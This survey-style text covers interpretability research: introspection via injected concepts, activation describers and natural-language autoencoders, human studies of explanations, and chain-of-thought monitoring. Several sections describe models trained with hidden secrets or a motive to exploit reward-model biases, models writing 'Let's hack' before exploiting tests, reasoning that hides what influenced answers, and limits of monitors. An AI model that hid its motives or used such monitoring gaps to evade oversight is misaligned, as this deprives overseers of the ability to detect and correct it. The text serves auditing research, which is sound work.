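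Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. An injection might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, but it didn't do so on unrelated questions whose answer is "no". The model might also claim a detection just so it can mention the word. When Lindsey invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

The model did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of injection trials, compared with 20% without an injection, but only two of the 50 answers hinted at the injected concept. The experiment can verify only part of a successful report. For example, it can confirm that the model detected "dust", but not its claim that the thought felt artificially prominent.

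### Noticing a change without identifying it

Later studies found that some models fail the "yes" control. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked small open models questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. An injection raised the score for "yes" on these questions as much as on the question about injected thoughts, so a "yes" from these models doesn't show whether they detected the concept. This objection doesn't apply directly to Opus 4.1, which passed Lindsey's version of the control.

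Larger open models provide better evidence. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could detect injections that had ended before it began to answer. The model wrote nothing while the injection was active, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own writing.

However, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models notice an anomaly after an injection but can't reliably identify the injected concept, and often guess a common word. Similarly, Lindsey found that when a variant of Opus 4 raised false alarms, its most frequent guesses were "apple" and "elephant". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes one explanation that Lederman and Mahowald considered. Injecting "volcano" might make an ordinary prompt look improbable, and the model could report that something is odd without access to the concept.

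*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that models can detect injections but questions whether this requires a representation of their own state, since they may just be sensitive to irregularities. This matters for a theory of introspection, but explaining an output depends more on whether the model can name the injected concept. A report that something is unusual doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

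Studies should therefore score detection and naming separately, as *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) does. That study also leaves out incoherent answers when it calculates detection rates, whereas Lindsey counts them as failures. If 40 of 100 answers are incoherent and 30 of the rest claim a detection, the rate is 50% by the first method and 30% by the second, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

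Training can improve detection a lot. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites a version of Qwen2.5-32B, trained by Rivera and Africa, that detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. But such training might give the model a new detector for this one task without improving its reports about anything else.

### Training a second model to describe activations

The other approach is to train a describer, a language model that takes activations as part of its input and produces text. It is usually a copy of the model whose activations it reads, since a copy already represents things in a similar way.

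In LatentQA, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, researchers give a model an instruction such as "talk like a pirate" and record its activations during a conversation. They then ask the describer about the model's tone or persona. Because they wrote the instruction, they know the correct answer, and they train the describer to minimise

L = −log p(correct answer | question, activations)

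This rewards answers that agree with what the researchers already know. As in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, it doesn't directly reward correct answers about things the researchers can't check.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used the same loss with more varied training data, about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive, and a task in which the describer predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the text that produced the activations. The prediction task needs no human labels, so they could make as many examples as they wanted. But it partly rewards the describer for recovering the text the model read rather than describing how the model interpreted it.

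*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) puts a bottleneck between the activations and the describer. An encoder compresses the activations into a few active concepts, and a decoder has to use them to predict the text that follows:

L = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens, active concepts)

This rewards concepts that are useful for prediction. As with a concept bottleneck model, a person can see which concepts the decoder received, although the concepts have no names.

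Natural-language autoencoders, or NLAs, use an English description as the bottleneck. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the model being studied. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R, which never receives h, tries to rebuild it from z. Training minimises the average of

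‖h − R(z)‖²

so a description is good, by this standard, if it lets the reconstructor recover the activation. Nobody has to supply the correct description or decide in advance what to ask. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an equivalent form of the error, 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the original and the rebuilt activation. The score therefore depends only on the activation's direction and not on its length.

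Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which compares the reconstructor's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gave an error of 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective doesn't require z to be readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. Some early runs did produce garbled text while the score improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

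### Finding hidden words and motives

Models with planted secrets are a harder test than ordinary conversations because the answer isn't in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Their describer was trained only on activations from the original model, so it couldn't have learned the words in training. With a single question, it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. On a second test, in which Llama 3.3 70B followed an instruction hidden in encoded text, the describer scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%.

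Some competing methods used only the model's text, without looking inside it, for instance by having it complete a phrase like "The secret is". The describer matched or beat the best of these on two of three tests of hidden knowledge but did worse on the third. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the describer's guesses are often wrong and come with no indication of uncertainty.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same kind of hidden motive as in the J-lens test, which was to exploit supposed biases of reward models. The model had learned about these biases from invented documents. An automated investigator could question the model and use various tools, but had no access to its training data. The investigator succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting such biases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports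 that it succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools.

This is an improvement, but the investigator still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. When that layer was two thirds of the way through the model, the NLA's text mentioned some of the individual biases, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. When the investigator could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, it found the invented research easily and the NLA didn't help.

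It is also unclear whether the words "reward model biases" came from the activation, from the verbalizer's own weights, or from both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on generic text, but both of its parts began as copies of the altered model, so their weights already contained information about the invented research. An investigator who wants to know what influenced a particular answer has to tell these sources apart, though one who only wants to discover the secret may not need to.

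The test would be cleaner if the describer had never learned the secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) trained for one model also works on lightly retrained versions of it, with little loss in the variance it explains. Researchers could therefore plant a secret in the retrained version and keep it out of the describer's training, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

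### Where the describer gets its answers

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that many apparent successes show only that a describer can recover the prompt and then answer from general knowledge. If the activation comes from a text about the United States and the question is about the country's currency, the describer can answer "dollar" just by recognising the country, even if the model that produced the activation never represented the currency.

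Researchers compared a describer trained on LatentQA's data with an ordinary copy of the same model that received the text but no activations. On six kinds of factual question, both averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B. With Ministral 8B, the describer averaged 61% and the ordinary copy 68%. In another test, they trained a network to reconstruct the prompt from the activations. An ordinary model given only this reconstruction matched or beat the describer on four of the six kinds of question. These questions therefore can't show whether a describer reads anything from the activations beyond the prompt.

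Li and colleagues then taught a model facts about invented people and gave the describer activations from prompts about those people. In one version of the data, people's names gave clues to their countries and tastes. The researchers shuffled the facts in a second version to remove those clues, and used made-up names and answers in a third. The table shows the share of correct answers with Llama.

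| Facts | Country: text only | Country: describer | Music: text only | Music: describer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names give clues | 36% | 72% | 9% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| Made-up names and answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The describer did well only when it could guess from the name. In the reverse test, Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the describer but not to the model that supplied the activations. The describer still gave the "correct" favourite food 45% of the time and the "correct" country 12%. Some may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but either way the describer was attributing its own knowledge or guesses to a model that knew none of the facts.

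These results don't rule out that describers read some information from activations. The planted facts may have been hard to find there, since a probe trained directly on activations in a related test got only 18 to 38% right. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their own shuffled facts, prompts that gave only a person's name, and describers that hadn't learned the facts. Training the describers on more varied data raised accuracy on open models from about 5% to 14%, and the describer for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The describers were therefore getting some information from the activations, but most of their answers were wrong.

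### Does rebuilding an activation reward the truth?

Unlike an ordinary describer, an NLA must produce a description that contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can do this and still be false. Their example is a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". A description might say this and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor, replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would not change the score.

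Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the input text from descriptions and found that deleting true claims usually raised the reconstructor's error more than deleting false ones. But the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They also found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. For a text about Korean royal history, for example, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true.

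These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. They don't test claims such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news". Šekrst and Geld point out that people most want an NLA to make this kind of claim, and that outside planted cases there is often no independent record to check it against.

The Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests more directly what the objective rewards. Some NLAs started with implausible descriptions, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs, and others with plausible ones. If rebuilding the activation strongly favoured the truth, training should have corrected the first group. Training raised the plausibility of that group's descriptions only from 0.08% to 0.7%, and lowered that of the second group's from 21% to 7.6%. It isn't known whether this holds for larger models. If it does, the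 sensible content of NLA descriptions comes largely from the summaries used at the start, not from the reconstruction objective.

Editing a description gives better evidence that part of it is right. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme with "grab it", and the NLA's description of its state at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added a scaled difference to the model's activation:

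h_new = h + α‖h‖ × (R(edited) − R(original)) / ‖R(edited) − R(original)‖

When the strength α was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and about half the time it rhymed with "mouse" or "house" as intended. But replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The planned rhyme may have had more influence at a different layer or been spread over several tokens.

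In another test, a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show the state affects the output, but note that it might represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, so calling it the model's "belief" about the reward claims more than the evidence shows.

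### Newer controls

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) confirms that describers are hard to evaluate because they may be reconstructing the prompt. It suggests training them differently, for instance with a better set of questions, activations from several layers, and text that the model itself has written. These changes might reduce the problem, but finding out whether they do would require a test that can't be solved from the prompt alone.

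In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests of this kind for Qwen3-8B. They chose properties that a text hints at but that the model is bad at stating, namely a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They worded the question about each property in 32 ways and asked each version twice, first giving the model the text and then giving it only NLA descriptions of activations from the text. The model did better with the descriptions for almost every wording.

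This is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found, and it suggests that the NLA can reveal information that the model doesn't report when asked. It doesn't mean that the information exists only in the activations, since Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. A describer that beats a weak text-only reader may therefore not beat a strong one.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the NLA's descriptions could explain Qwen's errors. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. They then asked a judge to work out from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the error. Performance on this test improved in the first 100 steps of training but not after that, and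 their improvements to the method didn't raise it.

They also cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other methods for reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. This seriously limits contrastive explanations, since even a vivid description of an activation may not show what would have changed the answer.

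Training for longer didn't always help. Descriptions became less likely to mention plausible methods for solving mathematics problems, and less useful for working out a book's date, even as the reconstruction score improved. The verbalizer may have replaced information a person would want with details more useful for rebuilding the activation.

To reduce made-up claims, Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which a language model judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. Earlier, when they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because a vague claim is harder to mark as wrong. The reward also can't directly correct false claims about the model's reasoning, because the judge can only check claims against the text.

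### Sentences compared with lists of words

The main advantage of a sentence is that it can express how concepts are related. In the investigation of the hidden motive, NLA descriptions labelled a recipe with unwanted chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected this chocolate with the model's other odd habits. A J-lens list might include "chocolate", "reward" and "bias", but a person would have to guess how they were connected. Sentences can also describe things that have no one-word name, such as a prompt injection.

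But the connection is also the part a describer can most easily invent. The J-lens applies a fixed calculation to an activation, so its words may be misleading, but it can't draw further conclusions from them. A describer is a full language model and can add an explanation that fits the words but wasn't in the activation. A direct question makes this worse because it suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to an NLA that mentions Russian without prompting than to a describer that agrees when asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian.

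Producing sentences also takes much more computation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at about 500 tokens each would take five million tokens. Training the NLA for the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, or about 576 processor-hours, not counting the initial training on summaries. The question-answering describer for the 70-billion-parameter Llama took 90 processor-hours on a newer chip. By contrast, the J-lens needs one average over about a thousand prompts, and then only a few matrix multiplications for each reading.

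Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the number of descriptions needed by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This worked well for finding passages in which Qwen had invented a record or a result, because the signs of invention were spread over the whole passage. The method was poor at finding secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of the model's answer and faded as the averaging window grew. Choosing how many tokens to average would therefore require some idea of how long the relevant state lasts.

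## Studies of whether people understand and decide better

To find out whether a description of a model's internal state helps the person who reads it, researchers give people a task, show the description to some of them, and compare the results. They mostly use four kinds of task:

- Prediction: people see a new input and say what the system will output.
- Error detection: people see a mixture of right and wrong outputs and say which to reject.
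- Correction: people change a value in the state, and the researchers check whether the output improves.
- Decision: people make the final judgement, such as a diagnosis, and the researchers compare it with the right answer.

Doing well on one of these tasks doesn't guarantee doing well on another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

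Asking people how satisfied they are with an explanation is easier than testing whether it improves their decisions, but their ratings can be misleading. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested displays that made people think before relying on an AI's advice, for instance by deciding for themselves first. The 199 participants accepted wrong advice less often with these displays than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the displays that helped most.

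### How many concepts people can use

Concept-based explanations often use many concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, give an example in which 37 weighted concepts explain why a model labelled a photograph "bedroom", starting with +4.2 for a bed and −1.5 for a coffee table. To find out how many concepts a person can handle, they recruited 125 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

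Each participant saw ten photographs. Three groups marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts appeared in each, and the display used their marks to calculate a score for each of four scene types. They then chose the type they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw only example photographs for each type.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people found | Model's output predicted | Median time per photograph |
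|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example photographs | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

All four groups scored above the 25% expected from guessing, so they learned something. The group shown eight concepts scored only 4.8 points higher than the group shown examples, and individual scores varied widely. If the groups were about equal in size, the standard error of that difference is roughly 7 points, so the study provides no real evidence that concepts worked better than examples.

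The figures for the three concept groups assume that people chose the type with the highest score. The researchers used only photographs where the true concepts gave the model's own answer, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The errors therefore came from people misreading the photographs, not from unfaithful explanations. In real use, explanations sometimes fail to match the model, which would add errors.

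Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. When participants could trade simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. But participants predicted the model about as accurately with 8 concepts as with 32, so the case for this limit depends more on time, recognition and preference than on prediction accuracy.

They also found that the concepts in an explanation depend on the labelled photographs used to produce it. For the same model, the explanation for a hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with one collection of photographs, and was "plaything" and "road" with another. Someone who read only one of these lists could not tell how much it depended on the choice of photographs.

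### Experts and concepts

The researchers who simulated corrections to concept bottleneck models assumed a perfect expert, copying the right values from the data. Real people miss things and are often unsure. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), Katherine Collins and colleagues had people relabel the bird attributes with degrees of certainty and used these labels as corrections. Existing models had trouble with uncertain corrections, and training on uncertain labels seemed to help. A radiologist would presumably recognise a bone spur more reliably than an online participant recognises a wall lamp, but the gains from simulated corrections are still best read as an upper limit.

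Doctors may also like explanations in their own terms without diagnosing any better. In *Dermatologist-like Explainable AI Enhances Trust and Confidence in Diagnosing Melanoma*, Tirtha Chanda and colleagues (2024) tested a system that names and marks the features dermatologists look for. With these explanations, the 116 dermatologists were more confident and trusted the system more than when they saw only its answer, but their diagnoses weren't significantly more accurate.

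### A tissue map between the scan and the referral

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a medical system with an intermediate state that clinicians can look at. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built the system to read OCT scans, three-dimensional pictures of the retina made with near-infrared light.

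A first network turns the scan into a tissue map, which gives each point one of 15 labels for healthy tissue, signs of disease or flaws in the image. A second network uses only this map to compute the probabilities of several diseases and suggest an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. The map plays the same role as the concept layer in a bottleneck model, but it also shows the location and shape of each labelled area. Because the second network is also a deep network, a clinician can see the map it uses but not how it reaches its answer.

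The first network learned from 877 scans in which people had labelled tissue, usually in about three of a scan's 128 slices. The second network learned from the maps of 14,884 scans. Some parts of a scan are ambiguous, so the researchers trained five versions of the first network. A clinician can compare their maps to see where they differ.

De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 new patients, using later medical records to establish the right referral. It was wrong for 5.5% of them. Eight experts judged the same scans, and the best two were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%. A network that went straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%, so using the map did not measurably reduce accuracy.

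When the researchers switched to another manufacturer's scanner, the error rate rose to 46.6%. They could see from the maps that the first network was labelling unfamiliar structures as extra layers of the retina. They retrained only that network, adding 152 labelled scans from the new device, and the error rate fell to 3.4% on 116 patients. An engineer can therefore use a readable state, such as these maps, to work out which half of a system has failed.

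De Fauw and colleagues expected the map to help clinicians, especially with difficult cases. The eight experts in their study all agreed on only 63.5% of patients, even with the clinical notes. But the experts made their decisions without seeing the map, so the study measured the system's accuracy, not whether the map helped clinicians.

### What optometrists did with the map

Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, tested the map on 30 optometrists at Moorfields. Each diagnosed ten cases without AI, ten with the system's diagnosis, and ten with both the diagnosis and the map. The researchers deliberately chose many cases for which the system had been wrong or undecided. The table shows how often the optometrists agreed with an ophthalmologist's in-person diagnosis.

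| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 242 of 300 (81%) | 224 of 300 (75%) | 204 of 300 (68%) |
| System right | not applicable | 199 of 210 (95%) | 174 of 210 (83%) |
| System wrong | not applicable | 25 of 90 (28%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |

The drop from 81% to 75% is weak evidence of harm, because it was no longer significant without the three cases of one condition. The further drop to 68% is more surprising. People copying the system's mistakes can't explain it, since they did worse with the map only when the system was right.

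Two cases account for most of this drop (16 of the 20 correct answers lost). In one, the system correctly diagnosed a normal eye, but the map marked small traces of a membrane on the retina. Seven optometrists diagnosed a membrane, and 23 gave the right answer, compared with 29 for a matched case without the map. In the other, the map marked small pockets of fluid in an eye with dry macular degeneration. Eleven optometrists diagnosed the wet form, which needs different treatment, and 19 gave the right answer, again compared with 29.

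Carmichael and colleagues explain that the people who labelled the training scans had marked every trace of a membrane, even those that didn't matter clinically. The second network then learned from experts' diagnoses which traces to ignore. The map's labels were arguably correct, and the system's diagnosis depended on nothing else, but the map still misled the optometrists because they couldn't see how little the traces affected the diagnosis. A contrastive explanation, such as how much membrane it would have taken to change the diagnosis, might have helped more.

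The size of the effect is uncertain. Each format had its own ten cases, and although the researchers matched them for diagnosis and difficulty, remaining differences between the eyes could have affected the results. The researchers also accept that a specialist could defend the other diagnosis in both of the cases above. Such borderline cases would be less common in a normal mix of patients.

*Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports a later clinical trial, HERMES, which compared ordinary referrals from high-street optometrists with referrals through a digital link to the hospital. The link reduced false-positive urgent referrals by 59%. A separate part of the trial, described in *Protocol for a qualitative study to explore acceptability, barriers and facilitators*, assessed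 the accuracy of the DeepMind system's automatic referral recommendations. The reduction is therefore evidence that the link helps, but it does not show whether clinicians benefit from seeing the tissue map.

### Trust in wrong outputs

The optometrists reported more trust in the system when they saw the map, although they agreed with it less often. Other studies have found that explanations make people agree more, even when the system is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong. People who saw explanations did no better overall than people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

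This kind of over-reliance can be hidden by a rise in accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the system is right with probability p, and a person accepts right advice with probability a and wrong advice with probability b. The person's accuracy is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If the system is right 80% of the time and a person accepts 70% of its advice, whether right or wrong, her accuracy is 62%. If an explanation persuades her to check less and accept 85%, her accuracy rises to 71%, but she catches only 15% of the system's mistakes instead of 30%. She would be right 80% of the time if she accepted everything, so a study of decisions should also compare people with the system working alone.

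One reply to these findings is that people do check explanations when checking is worth the effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), using mazes in five studies with 731 participants. Over-reliance on the AI depended on how hard the maze and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a hard task much easier to check.

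This seems a better account than a general rule that explanations cause misplaced trust. Buçinca and colleagues' results fit it too, since their displays made people do some of the thinking anyway. It also suggests that high-level states will be more useful when people can check them. Someone can quickly check "red wing" against a photograph, but readers can rarely check a claim about a language model's motives, so a false claim could be as persuasive as a true one.

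### Showing what a game-playing agent expects

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers about agents that learn from rewards. Some of the methods explain an agent's whole policy, some a sequence of events and others a single action. One way to explain an action is to show the outcomes the agent expects from each option. The designer trains the agent to predict different kinds of reward separately and add them up:

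Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Suppose attacking on the left is worth 9 for damage to the enemy and −6 for the agent's own losses, and attacking on the right is worth 7 and −2. The totals are 3 and 5, so the agent attacks on the right because the smaller expected losses there outweigh the extra damage it would do on the left. This explanation is contrastive, and it is faithful because the agent chooses the action with the highest total.

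Andrew Anderson and colleagues tested such explanations in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), with 124 people and a simple strategy game. One group saw bars showing the agent's expected rewards, another saw which parts of the screen influenced the agent, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the control group at describing how the agent made its decisions. With about 31 people in each group, the study might have been too small to detect a modest effect from the bars alone.

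Prashan Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, tested 120 people who watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II. People who received explanations connecting each action to its expected results through a chain of named variables predicted the agent's behaviour better than people who received two simpler kinds of explanation. The chain may have helped by showing how one variable leads to another, which the tissue map did not show.

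Summaries made of abstract states, such as Bekkemoen and Langseth's groups of situations, also need to be tested with people, because a summary could perform as well as the agent and still have too many states for a person to follow. Saulières also notes that few methods in this field show what would have to change for the agent to act differently, although people mostly ask why one thing happened rather than another.

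### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The studies so far used states that people already had words for. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is stronger than any human player, so it may represent concepts that people have no words for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find such concepts and teach them to people.

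They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separate the line of play it prefers from a weaker alternative. If z⁺ is the activation for a position in the preferred line and z⁻ the activation for one in the weaker line, the direction v has to satisfy

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for many such pairs, while using as few of the activations as possible. The researchers kept only directions that seemed absent from human games and that they could teach to another network through examples. They then picked positions that illustrated each direction well.

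Four grandmasters each worked through 36 to 48 positions. They first chose moves unaided, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally chose moves in new positions. They received no names or definitions for the concepts, so they had to work out each concept from the moves. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
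| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

These percentages are consistent with 12 positions per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the four players found 13 of 52 moves before and 24 of 52 afterwards, and the fourth player improved by one position. If each player's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all four would have risen one time in 16.

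The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the extracted concepts contributed. Schut and colleagues compared each grandmaster only with their own earlier score. Scores may have risen because the players had warmed up, because the later positions were easier, or because the players had learned that AlphaZero tends to play moves that look strange to people. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen without the concepts would help separate these explanations. With so few players, the study shows that strong players can probably learn something from well-chosen examples of AlphaZero's play, but not how much a typical grandmaster would gain or whether they would win more games.

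It also doesn't show what the grandmasters learned. A player who finds the right move in a new position may have grasped the concept that the direction represents, or may have formed a different idea that leads to the same move. Testing positions where the two ideas lead to different moves could show which one the player learned, but someone would first have to put the player's idea into words.

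## Reports from deployed systems

Before releasing a language model, developers can't test it in every situation it will encounter, so they supplement behavioural tests with readings of the model's state. They publish some of the results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The easiest state to read is the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text it produces before its answer and uses as input as it continues. Like the activations, this text can hold intermediate results, although it is separate from them.

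According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic can return the raw text of its models' reasoning to customers, while OpenAI gives them only summaries. A summary may omit important details, so most outsiders can't check OpenAI's claims about its models' reasoning.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

In a transformer, information moves from each layer to the next and from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can't move from a late layer back to an early one. The only way back is through the text. The last layer produces a token, and the first layer reads that token on the next pass. A model with L layers can therefore carry out at most about L steps that depend on each other before it writes anything. If it writes T tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of steps is about

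L × (T + 1)

In the J-lens readings, Opus 4.5 finished a three-step calculation only in its final layers, so a much longer calculation would presumably not have fit in the available layers.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argues for monitoring models' written reasoning because a transformer has to use it as working memory on hard enough tasks. People can usually understand this reasoning because the model learned to write from human text. An automated monitor can read it and flag signs of misbehaviour. For example, models that were about to exploit a flaw in a test have written things like "Let's hack".

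On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning out of habit, without needing to. Korbak and colleagues call this propensity, as opposed to necessity, and expect it to be less reliable. Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, only some of that reasoning is guaranteed to appear in the text. The rest could stay in the activations, and some harmful actions need hardly any reasoning.

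### Whether models mention what influenced them

Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the answer to B, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues published one such study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in 2025. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites it for the finding that models often rely on hints without mentioning them.

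In a similar test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In the other 41% of cases, DeepSeek-R1's explanation left out the factor that decided its answer.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which the same model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time on logical puzzles, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Chance can distort the measured rate, since a model's answers vary from run to run. For example, 15 answers might change to match the hint when five of them would have changed anyway. If the model mentions the hint in nine of the ten cases where it mattered and in none of the other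 five, the measured rate is 60% instead of 90%.

Hint tests mostly measure propensity, because a model can copy a suggested answer without any long calculation. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, on which monitors did worse when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when a condition shaped the intermediate steps. A low rate of mentioning hints is therefore weak evidence that a model could carry out a long, complicated plan without writing about it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with no hints added.

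A model's written reasoning can also be useful to a monitor without explaining the computation. Li, Ma and colleagues studied three open models in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026). When the models looked for security flaws, probes and ablations suggested that the activations contained relevant information and influenced the output, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common answer. When the models answered factual questions with a hint from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven kinds of analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A developer's good monitoring results therefore don't show that the written reasoning is faithful.

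### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites this as a reason to develop auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

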